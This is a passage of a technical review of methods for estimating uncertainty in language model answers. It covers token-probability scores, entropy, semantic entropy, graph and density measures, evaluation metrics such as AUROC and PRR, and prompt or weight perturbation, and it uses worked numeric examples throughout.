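# Estimating the uncertainty of language model outputs: methods based on perturbation, gradients, attention, examples and verbal explanation

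## What an uncertainty score measures and how it is tested

Uncertainty estimation for large language models means computing a number that indicates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Large language models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. They produce true and false statements in the same fluent prose, so detecting the false ones requires evidence other than style. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that neither the facts nor the supplied context support.

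An uncertainty score is a number that estimates how unreliable a language model's answer is. A program computes it for a prompt or for an answer, and a system can then withhold answers with high scores or pass them to a person. Most uncertainty scores are based on the model's own behaviour, so they don't require checking each claim against an outside source. Fact-checkers usually depend on knowledge bases, which are generally incomplete (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*).

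### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

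Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and each complete answer is a path from the root. Asked for the capital of Scotland, a model might follow one path to "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", another to "It is Edinburgh", and occasionally one to "Glasgow". Temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each token is drawn, changes the probability on every branch, so they conclude that a different temperature amounts to a different model. They also ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary, because an uncertainty figure means little without that information.

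The simplest score multiplies the probabilities along one path. For a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, the sequence probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.64.

Long answers fare badly under this rule, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a sequence probability of 0.35, about the same as the three-token answer, although the model put 0.9 on every step. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divide by length when they compare sequences. Perplexity does the same on a different scale:

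perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ ln P(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁) ).

For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the logarithms add up to −1.02 and average −0.34, which gives a perplexity of about 1.4. A perplexity of 1 means that the model put all its probability on the tokens it produced, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to a coin toss at every token. The ten tokens at 0.9 have a perplexity of 1.11, which is clearly better than that of the three-token answer.

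However, averaging can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model generates a sentence of twenty tokens, giving nineteen routine tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining one, a date, only 0.1. The perplexity is 1.13, which looks excellent even though the model was unsure of the one token a reader cares about. The sequence probability is 0.08, which still reflects the uncertainty about the date. Some methods instead use the probability of the least likely token as the score, and others weight each token by how much it contributes to the meaning.

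Sequence probability and perplexity look only at the tokens that the model produced. Token entropy takes in the alternatives as well. At one position it is

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w),

summed over every token w in the vocabulary. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, H is 0.69. If one token has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, H is 2.65, even though the favoured token has the same probability in both cases. To get a score for a whole answer, a program takes the mean or the maximum over positions.

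The entropy formula can also be applied to whole answers instead of tokens, but the sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Malinin and Gales estimate the sum from a limited set of answers. Plain entropy also counts a choice of wording as uncertainty about the answer, because "Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" are separate sequences. According to Vashurin and colleagues, a score should usually ignore that kind of variation.

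### Questions, answers and truth

Some scores measure uncertainty about a question and others measure confidence in one answer to it, but writers often use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish them by writing U(x) for the uncertainty of a question x and C(x, s) for the confidence in a particular answer s. Entropy over answers is an example of U, and sequence probability is an example of C.

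U and C can diverge in either direction. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.97 and three other cities 0.01 each. The entropy is low, 0.17, so the question looks easy. But if the model samples Glasgow, the confidence in the answer the user receives is 0.01. Now suppose one answer has a probability of 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly over forty others. The entropy is 2.15, about three times that of an even split between two answers, yet the leading answer is more probable than either answer in the even split. A system needs U to decide whether to ask the user for more detail, and C to decide whether to show an answer it has already produced.

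Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. A language model computes how probable a string of tokens is after a given prompt, and this sequence probability is only one candidate for that estimate. Neither measures truth, and a wrong answer can have a high sequence probability if the training text repeats the mistake often enough.

The table illustrates the differences with four questions put to a hypothetical model. For each question, it gives the probability of each distinct answer, treating different wordings of the same answer as one, and the entropy over those answers.

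| Question | The imagined model's answers | Entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, about 1.00 | about 0 | yes |
| In what year was a certain minor painter born? | ten different years, 0.10 each | 2.30 | no (a guess) |
| Which man-made structure is visible from the Moon? | the Great Wall of China, about 1.00 | about 0 | no |
| Who was President Bush's vice-president? | Dan Quayle 0.50, Dick Cheney 0.50 | 0.69 | yes, either |

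Uncertainty scores work best on the painter question. The model lacks the fact, so its probability spreads over many years and the entropy is high. The Moon question has a false premise, since no man-made structure is visible from there to the naked eye. But the Great Wall is a popular belief, and the imagined model repeats it every time, so the entropy is the same as for the Paris question.

The Bush question produces high entropy for a different reason. There were two Presidents Bush. Quayle was vice president under the father and Cheney under the son, and the model has learned both facts. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 uncertainty scores on five models, distinguishes three situations. If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should abstain or look the answer up. If a clear question has several right answers ("name an animal that lives in the desert"), any of them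 will do. If the question is unclear, as the Bush question is, the system should ask what the user meant. A single score cannot show which of these responses is appropriate.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have an older, partly overlapping distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data, for instance because a question has several valid answers. More documents about vice-presidents would not show which Bush the user had in mind, although one more word from the user would. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, one document with the painter's birth date might settle the painter question.

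Information theory offers a way to pull the two apart. In place of one network with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets), imagine many networks, each with weights θ that fit the training data about equally well. Average their predictions and take the entropy of the average. That is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two terms:

H[y | x] = E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y ; θ | x].

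The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the entropies of the networks' individual predictions. It measures the uncertainty that remains whatever weights a network has, which Malinin and Gales interpret as aleatoric. The second term is the mutual information between the output and the weights, which is large when the networks disagree. They interpret it as epistemic, reasoning that where the data determines an answer, every network that fits the data should give that answer.

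Suppose two networks both give 0.5 to Quayle and 0.5 to Cheney on the Bush question. Their average is an even split, so the total entropy is 0.69. Each network alone also has entropy 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. On the painter question, suppose the first network is certain of 1868 and the second is certain of 1871. The average is again an even split with a total entropy of 0.69, but each network alone has entropy zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. A single network that split 50–50 on both questions would have the same entropy for each, so its entropy could not distinguish the two cases. On the Moon question, both networks are certain of the Great Wall, so both terms are zero.

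The formula needs a collection of networks, but a deployed language model is only one. Most people cannot train dozens of copies, so researchers approximate the collection by perturbing or lightly retraining a single model. They disagree about how well the split holds under this approximation. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) treat the split as only an approximate way to analyze uncertainty, and Herbold and Lemmerich drop it from their framework altogether.

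### Testing whether a score ranks answers well

Researchers cannot measure a model's true uncertainty directly, so they test a score against something they can check, nearly always the correctness of the model's answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 used correctness. The experimenter collects questions with reference answers, runs the model, marks each answer right or wrong, and checks how closely the scores correspond to the marks.

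Marking answers as right or wrong can introduce errors. A program that requires an exact match will fail "10 cents" when the reference is "$0.10". Counting shared words is more lenient but can pass a wrong answer phrased like the right one. Many researchers therefore now use another language model to mark answers, which introduces that model's biases. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often don't state their marking rule and that readers then compare results obtained under different rules.

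The most common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Two of the four test questions have wrong answers and two have right ones, which makes four pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer about the painter has higher entropy than both right answers, those about Paris and the vice-president. The wrong answer about the Great Wall has the same entropy as the Paris answer and lower entropy than the vice-president answer. Counting the tie as half, entropy ranks 2.5 of the 4 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.625.

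Changing the grade of one answer can change the AUROC, even when the model and its scores stay the same. The grader in *Why Don't You Know?* counts any direct answer to an unclear question as an error, because the model should have asked for clarification. Under that rule, the vice-president answer is wrong, Paris is the only right answer left, and the AUROC rises to 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, is closer to how a system would use a score. Discard the most uncertain answer, then the next, and keep track of the average quality of what remains. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library of uncertainty scores, gives the standard definition:

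PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for a perfect score − area for random rejection).

Each area lies under the curve that plots the quality of the remaining answers against the share discarded. With the original marks, rejection by entropy discards the painter first, then the vice-president, then one of the two tied answers. The share of correct answers among those that remain is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 1/2, where the last value is an average over the tie. A perfect score would discard the two wrong answers first, giving 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1, while random rejection stays at 1/2. If we take the mean of each row as its area, the areas are 0.54 for entropy, 0.79 for the perfect score and 0.50 for random rejection, so the PRR is (0.54 − 0.50)/(0.79 − 0.50), or about 0.14. The example stops after discarding three of the four answers, and *Why Don't You Know?* also caps rejection at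 75 per cent, because a system that rejects everything is useless.

Random ordering gives a PRR of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so a PRR of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.625 can't be compared directly. The AUROC also gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, while the PRR is especially lowered by a wrong answer with a very low uncertainty score, such as the one about the Great Wall. That answer stays in as others are rejected, so it makes up a growing share of those that remain.

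AUROC and PRR can rank the same methods differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested a range of uncertainty scores on answers to 1,000 trivia questions from LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model. Self-Detection, which paraphrases the question and looks for disagreement among the answers, had an AUROC of 0.780 and a PRR of 0.590. MARS, which weights token probabilities by their contribution to the answer, had a lower AUROC of 0.763 but a higher PRR of 0.635.

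### Testing whether the numbers mean what they say

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A doctor who reads "90 per cent" next to a diagnosis also needs the confidence to be well calibrated. This means that nine in ten of all answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other value.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it contains. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are correct, while another ten each have a confidence of 0.6 and six are correct, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.1.

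Liang and colleagues note that a low calibration error is easy to get. In the example, 13 of 20 answers are right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.65 brings the calibration error to zero, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because a constant score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The original confidences have a higher calibration error but also a higher AUROC, 0.55. A score can also rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one gets 0.98, the ranking is perfect, but the confidences are far too high for a set in which 65% of the answers are right.

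The Brier score is meant to combine both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over the twenty answers, the original confidences average 0.245. The constant 0.65 does slightly better, at 0.2275, even though it carries no information about individual answers. A reader who saw only the Brier score would choose the constant here, so it is worth checking a ranking measure as well.

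Calibration error and the Brier score apply only to numbers between 0 and 1 that can be read as probabilities. Many uncertainty scores, such as an entropy of 2.30, can't be read this way. Vashurin and colleagues convert such scores using a held-out set of graded answers. One of their methods sorts the set into bins by uncertainty score and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence for any new answer that falls there. The conversion requires graded answers similar to those it will be applied to.

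Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Much of the published evidence therefore concerns which of two answers is more likely to be wrong, but not how likely either one is to be wrong.

### How to sort the methods

The choice of score depends first on the user's access to the model. White-box methods need the model's token probabilities or its internals, such as the weights or the hidden states (the vectors that represent each token inside the network). Black-box methods need only the generated text, so they work on commercial models offered through a web service. Kang and colleagues add a gray-box class for services that provide token probabilities and little else. Computation is a separate constraint. In the inventory by Vashurin and colleagues, sequence probability and perplexity are white-box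 and need almost no extra computation, whereas most black-box methods sample many answers and need much more.

Methods can also be sorted by the signal they use, under five headings taken from research on explaining language models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) introduces its experiments with a list of ways to explain what a language model does: perturbing the input, following gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes inside the network), inspecting attention weights (which govern how much each earlier token contributes to the current one), comparing with examples, and having the model explain itself in words. Each of these five signals has also been used to build uncertainty scores, so the headings carry over reasonably well, although a signal that helps to explain an answer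 does not necessarily reveal whether the answer is true.

Most surveys of uncertainty methods group them differently from this report. Liu and colleagues sort methods by the source of the uncertainty (the input, the reasoning, the parameters or the prediction) and by how much computation they need. Kang and colleagues sort by algorithm, and Liang and colleagues by the point in the network's computation where a method takes its measurement. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, cover only black-box methods and sort them into five groups, including one in which several models debate or check each other. They tested 24 methods and found none that was best in every setting.

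Plain token probabilities, which fit under none of Tanneru and colleagues' headings, are the baseline for judging other methods, and they are hard to beat by much. On the 539 questions in *Why Don't You Know?* with a single right answer, sequence probability had an average PRR of 0.580 across the five models. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, had 0.589. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.611, and the best of the 16 scores, a sampling method called semantic density, reached 0.644.

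## Resampling the answer: agreement among repeated responses

Semantic entropy and semantic density both begin by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. This is the mildest way to perturb a model, because only the random choice of tokens differs between runs. Stronger perturbations reword the prompt or alter the weights.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argue in *SelfCheckGPT* that if a model learned about a subject in training, its sampled answers should be similar and contain consistent facts. If it makes the facts up, the samples are likely to diverge and may contradict one another. A score based on this agreement assumes that a model that knows the answer will repeat it, that a model that guesses will vary its answers, and that the program comparing the answers can tell when two of them mean the same thing.

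### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much answers disagree in meaning rather than wording. The method samples several answers to the same question and tests pairs of them for entailment, where A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The test includes the question because an answer like "Paris" isn't a statement on its own and so entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

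A natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a small language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, does the testing. The program takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing group, and either adds it to a group that matches or starts a new one. The probability of a group c is the sum of the sequence probabilities of its answers:

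P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c.

After rescaling these sums to add up to 1, the program computes the entropy over groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x).

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The plain entropy of these three answers is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

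Where a service hides the token probabilities, the program can use each group's share of the answers as its probability, so a group with six of ten answers gets 0.6. Suppose we sample ten answers to each of the four test questions. All ten name Paris as the capital of France, so the semantic entropy is 0. For the painter's birth year, suppose the model now gives one year more probability than the others, instead of spreading it evenly over ten, and the answers split 6/3/1. The semantic entropy is then 0.90. All ten answers to the Moon question name the Great Wall, which gives 0 again, and the answers to the vice-president question split 5/5 between Quayle and Cheney, which gives 0.69.

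Drawing a thousand more samples from this model would not separate the true answer about Paris from the false one about the Great Wall. A system that withholds every answer scoring above 0.5 would withhold the painter's birth year and the vice-president answer, which is correct either way, but would still give the false answer about the Great Wall.

### The 2024 study

The best-known test of the method is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary in this sense if an irrelevant detail, such as the random seed, can change it. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

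They ran six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer. GPT-4 marked the best answer against the reference answer.

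Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Counting answers worked about as well as summing their probabilities, so semantic entropy can also be used with models that provide only text.

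The evaluation counted all wrong answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors, because semantic entropy, which catches only confabulations, outperformed methods that can also catch other errors. The inference is reasonable for models of that period answering short factual questions without the source text.

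### From groups to degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy classifies every pair of answers as either the same in meaning or different. In one case from the 2024 study, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

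Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, avoid this by treating the m sampled answers as points in a graph. The link between answers i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ from 0 to 1, which is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. For the year and the full date, that would be about 0.5. The degree of an answer, dᵢ, is the sum of its weights to all the answers, itself included. This gives a confidence for each answer and an uncertainty for the question:

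C(x, sᵢ) = dᵢ / m and U(x) = 1 − (Σ dᵢ) / m².

Their second measure is a continuous count of meanings. Let W be the matrix of weights and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), known as the normalized graph Laplacian, has m eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m that describe how the graph falls into clusters. The score is

U(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ).

If the answers form separate groups, with weights of 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all the other eigenvalues are 1. The score is then the number of groups. One "1998" and two full dates are not fully separate, so their score is 1.3, closer to one meaning than to two.

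The third measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which places similar answers close together. An answer's distance from the average position indicates how unusual it is, and the combined distances give the uncertainty for the question. The table shows all the measures for the four test questions, using weights of exactly 1 or 0 and one eigenvector per group.

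| Question | Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy | Degree | Eigenvalue sum | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter's birth year | 6/3/1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Structure visible from the Moon | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bush's vice-president | 5/5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |

Every column ranks the questions in the same order, because all four measures summarize the same ten answers. In experiments with 20 samples per question, Lin and colleagues found that the choice of graph measure mattered less than how similarity was computed. Similarity based on entailment did better than similarity based on the absence of contradiction. When asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, one model gave ten mostly useless answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these answers contradict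 each other, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low, while the entailment-based score was correctly high.

On trivia questions answered by the first LLaMA model, keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The measures also work well on newer models, where *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rates degree and the eigenvalue sum best overall among 21 methods. Later variants mostly change how the graph is summarized. Kernel language entropy, for example, turns the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1 and takes their entropy, which is high when the graph has many disconnected clusters (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026).

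Semantic entropy also scores only the question, not the individual answer, so for the painter it is 0.90 whether the user receives the year that came up six times or the year that came up once. The software package described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) has to choose an answer to accompany the score, and can select the most common wording from the most probable group.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score each answer separately. They compare the answer y* with M different reference answers y₁, …, y_M from the same model:

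density(y*) = Σ p(yᵢ | x) K(y*, yᵢ) / Σ p(yᵢ | x), where K = 1 − P(contradiction) − ½ P(neutral).

K is 1 for an equivalent answer, ½ for an unrelated one and 0 for a contradictory one. If the three years given for the painter question have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and contradict one another, their densities are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The references come from a search for probable answers that differ from each other. Since their probabilities serve as weights, each answer needs to appear only once, and four references were enough in most cases. In practice p is a length-normalized probability, so the method needs token probabilities.

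Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of seven models and four question sets, and degree had the best in the other two. On trivia questions with LLaMA-3 8B, semantic density scored 0.866, degree 0.796 and semantic entropy 0.662. But the comparison disadvantaged semantic entropy. Qiu and Miikkulainen scored every distinct answer to a question, and semantic entropy gives all answers to the same question the same score, so it cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones. They also computed it from the deliberately varied references, although it assumes random samples. The result is good evidence for using semantic density to score individual answers, but it doesn't show how large the method's advantage would be when a system has only one answer per question to judge.

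### Longer texts

Two accurate biographies of the same person may have few claims in common, so sorting whole passages by meaning would put nearly every one in a group of its own. Manakul and colleagues' method, SelfCheckGPT, instead scores one sentence at a time. The model writes a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, and a program checks each sentence of the main passage against all 20.

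They tried five ways to check a sentence, including word overlap and multiple-choice questions about the text. One of the five uses an NLI classifier. For sentence r and sampled passage Sₙ, let z_c and z_e be the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The sentence's score is the average over the N samples of

P(contradict | r, Sₙ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e)).

Another version asks a language model whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the results. A sentence that 15 of 20 samples support scores 0.25.

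SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages and found only 27% accurate. SelfCheckGPT detected the inaccurate sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did, and the best version was the one that asks a language model whether the repeated responses support each sentence.

The method works poorly when a sample doesn't mention the claim being checked. The NLI formula leaves out the neutral label, so the score for such a sample depends on whether the entailment or contradiction score is larger, though neither is relevant. In the version that asks a language model, an omission counts the same as a contradiction, so a true but minor detail can look invented. Vashurin and colleagues exclude sampling methods from their tests on individual claims for this reason.

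Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids the problem of omissions but takes more steps. A language model splits a biography into claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the program averages the semantic entropies over the questions. They tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures, 45 of them false. The method had a clearly higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

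### Whether repetition indicates knowledge

The results of Kuhn and colleagues support the first two premises on average. When they sampled ten answers per trivia question from a 30-billion-parameter model, the answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

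But the 1.89 also means that a model often varies its answers to questions it gets right. Some of this variation comes from questions with several acceptable answers, some from differences in precision, and some from sampling improbable continuations. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

The second premise, that guesses don't repeat, matters more because a system that trusts repeated answers depends on it. Guesses can repeat by chance. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will contain that year about 35% of the time. Errors that the model learned from its training text are more serious. Farquhar and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both say that their methods are not designed to catch such errors. On questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic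 entropy.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what kind of uncertainty resampling measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as aleatoric uncertainty over meanings, whereas Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge. The first reading fits the mathematics better, since all the samples come from one network and mutual information requires several. But a single network that lacks a fact may still spread its probability over many answers, which raises semantic entropy just as an unclear question does.

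### Errors in the meaning test

To check the third premise, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand. Their classifier judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. However, each semantic entropy score depends on several judgements. Grouping ten equivalent answers requires nine comparisons with the first. If each judgement had an independent 92.7% chance of being right, all nine would be right only about half the time. Wrongly separating one answer leaves groups of nine and one, which raises the semantic entropy from 0 to 0.33. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because many answers have identical wording and are easy to match.

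Grouping also assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin and colleagues point out that an NLI classifier doesn't guarantee this, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

Methods called semantic entropy differ in how they test whether two answers mean the same thing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between sentences, but for their biographies they went back to a small classifier with a looser rule, which accepted entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicted the other. For work in several languages, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces entailment with vector similarity. It groups answers whose vectors have a cosine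 similarity above 0.75, a threshold chosen with the help of native speakers. Similarity is a weaker requirement than entailment, since two sentences that differ only in a name or date can be very similar and still contradict each other.

### Temperature and the number of samples

At temperature 0 every sample is the same, so all these scores are meaningless. Higher temperatures make the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that such details made little difference.

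The scores change with temperature even where the ranking is stable, so a threshold set at one temperature does not carry over to another. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.07. At temperature 2 they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56.

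*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, yet gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. The paper concludes that the model was confident about each token but not about the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because if "D" had a probability above 0.999, five samples drawn under the same settings would almost certainly all be "D". The samples probably came from different settings, in which case the disagreement depends partly on the choice of settings.

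The number of samples, k, also limits semantic entropy, which cannot exceed ln k (1.61 for five samples and 2.30 for ten). *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides by ln k to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten birth years, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples contain six or seven different years on average and give an entropy of about 1.8.

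Such an underestimate does little harm to a ranking of questions as long as it affects uncertain questions in a similar way. Lin and colleagues found that three samples gave a clear improvement and that more samples usually helped further. Another option is to choose better samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* steers the model towards answers that differ in meaning and reports better results than ordinary sampling on several question sets.

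### The cost of extra generations

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Comparing them takes little, since ten answers need at most 45 comparisons and the classifier is usually much smaller than the model under test. The procedure in the 2024 study generates eleven answers where a user needs one. Its version for biographies takes 18 short answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test. SelfCheckGPT generates about 3,700 tokens to check a passage of 185, and its version that asks a language model adds about 160 queries per passage. Once generated, the answers can be reused. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes several scores from the same 20 answers and combines them into one confidence estimate.

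*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the hidden states in a single run and so avoid generating five to ten times as much text. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses only part of one answer. Its score is based on logits, the numbers a network computes for each possible token before converting them to probabilities. For each generated token, the program adds up the largest positive logits. It keeps the few tokens with the highest totals, stops generating once that set has not changed for a while, and averages their totals.

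Zhu and colleagues compared this partial-answer score with semantic entropy on two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4. On questions about news articles, semantic entropy with Qwen3.5 had an AUROC of 0.761, while the partial-answer score had 0.750 and used an average of 11.7 tokens. On questions about medical records, the partial-answer score had the higher AUROC, 0.770 compared with 0.667, and used 38 tokens while semantic entropy used 430.

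Most of that saving comes from generating one answer instead of ten. Stopping early reduced the count only from 43 tokens to 38 because the answers were already short, and the method hasn't been tested on long texts. Zhu and colleagues also give little reason why large logits should indicate an unreliable answer, arguing mainly that tokens with large logits strongly influence the response. On the medical questions, the score failed with Llama 3, an older model, which they attribute to poorly calibrated logits. Unlike counting answers, the method also requires access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

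## Perturbing the prompt, the weights or the hidden states

Resampling changes only the random draw of tokens, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer will repeat it. Perturbation methods also change something that shouldn't affect an answer the model has learned well, then check whether the answer changes. They can reword the prompt without changing its meaning or the model. They can alter the weights, provided the altered network still fits the training data about as well as the original. Or they can leave the prompt and stored weights alone and disturb the hidden states during a run, by a small enough amount that the model still works normally.

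For prompts, *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact definition of what must stay the same. Let z be an interpretation of the prompt x. A rewording x′ preserves the meaning if p(z | x′) ≈ p(z | x), so a prompt with two possible readings must keep both of them in about the same proportions. The model's sensitivity is the average difference between its answers to the original and its answers to the rewordings:

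S(x) = E_x′[ D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x′) ) ],

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An ideal model should respond similarly to inputs with the same meaning, which is the premise of *Inv-Entropy* (2025) and of most work on rewording. A high S would then be a sign of an unreliable answer.

### Rewording the prompt

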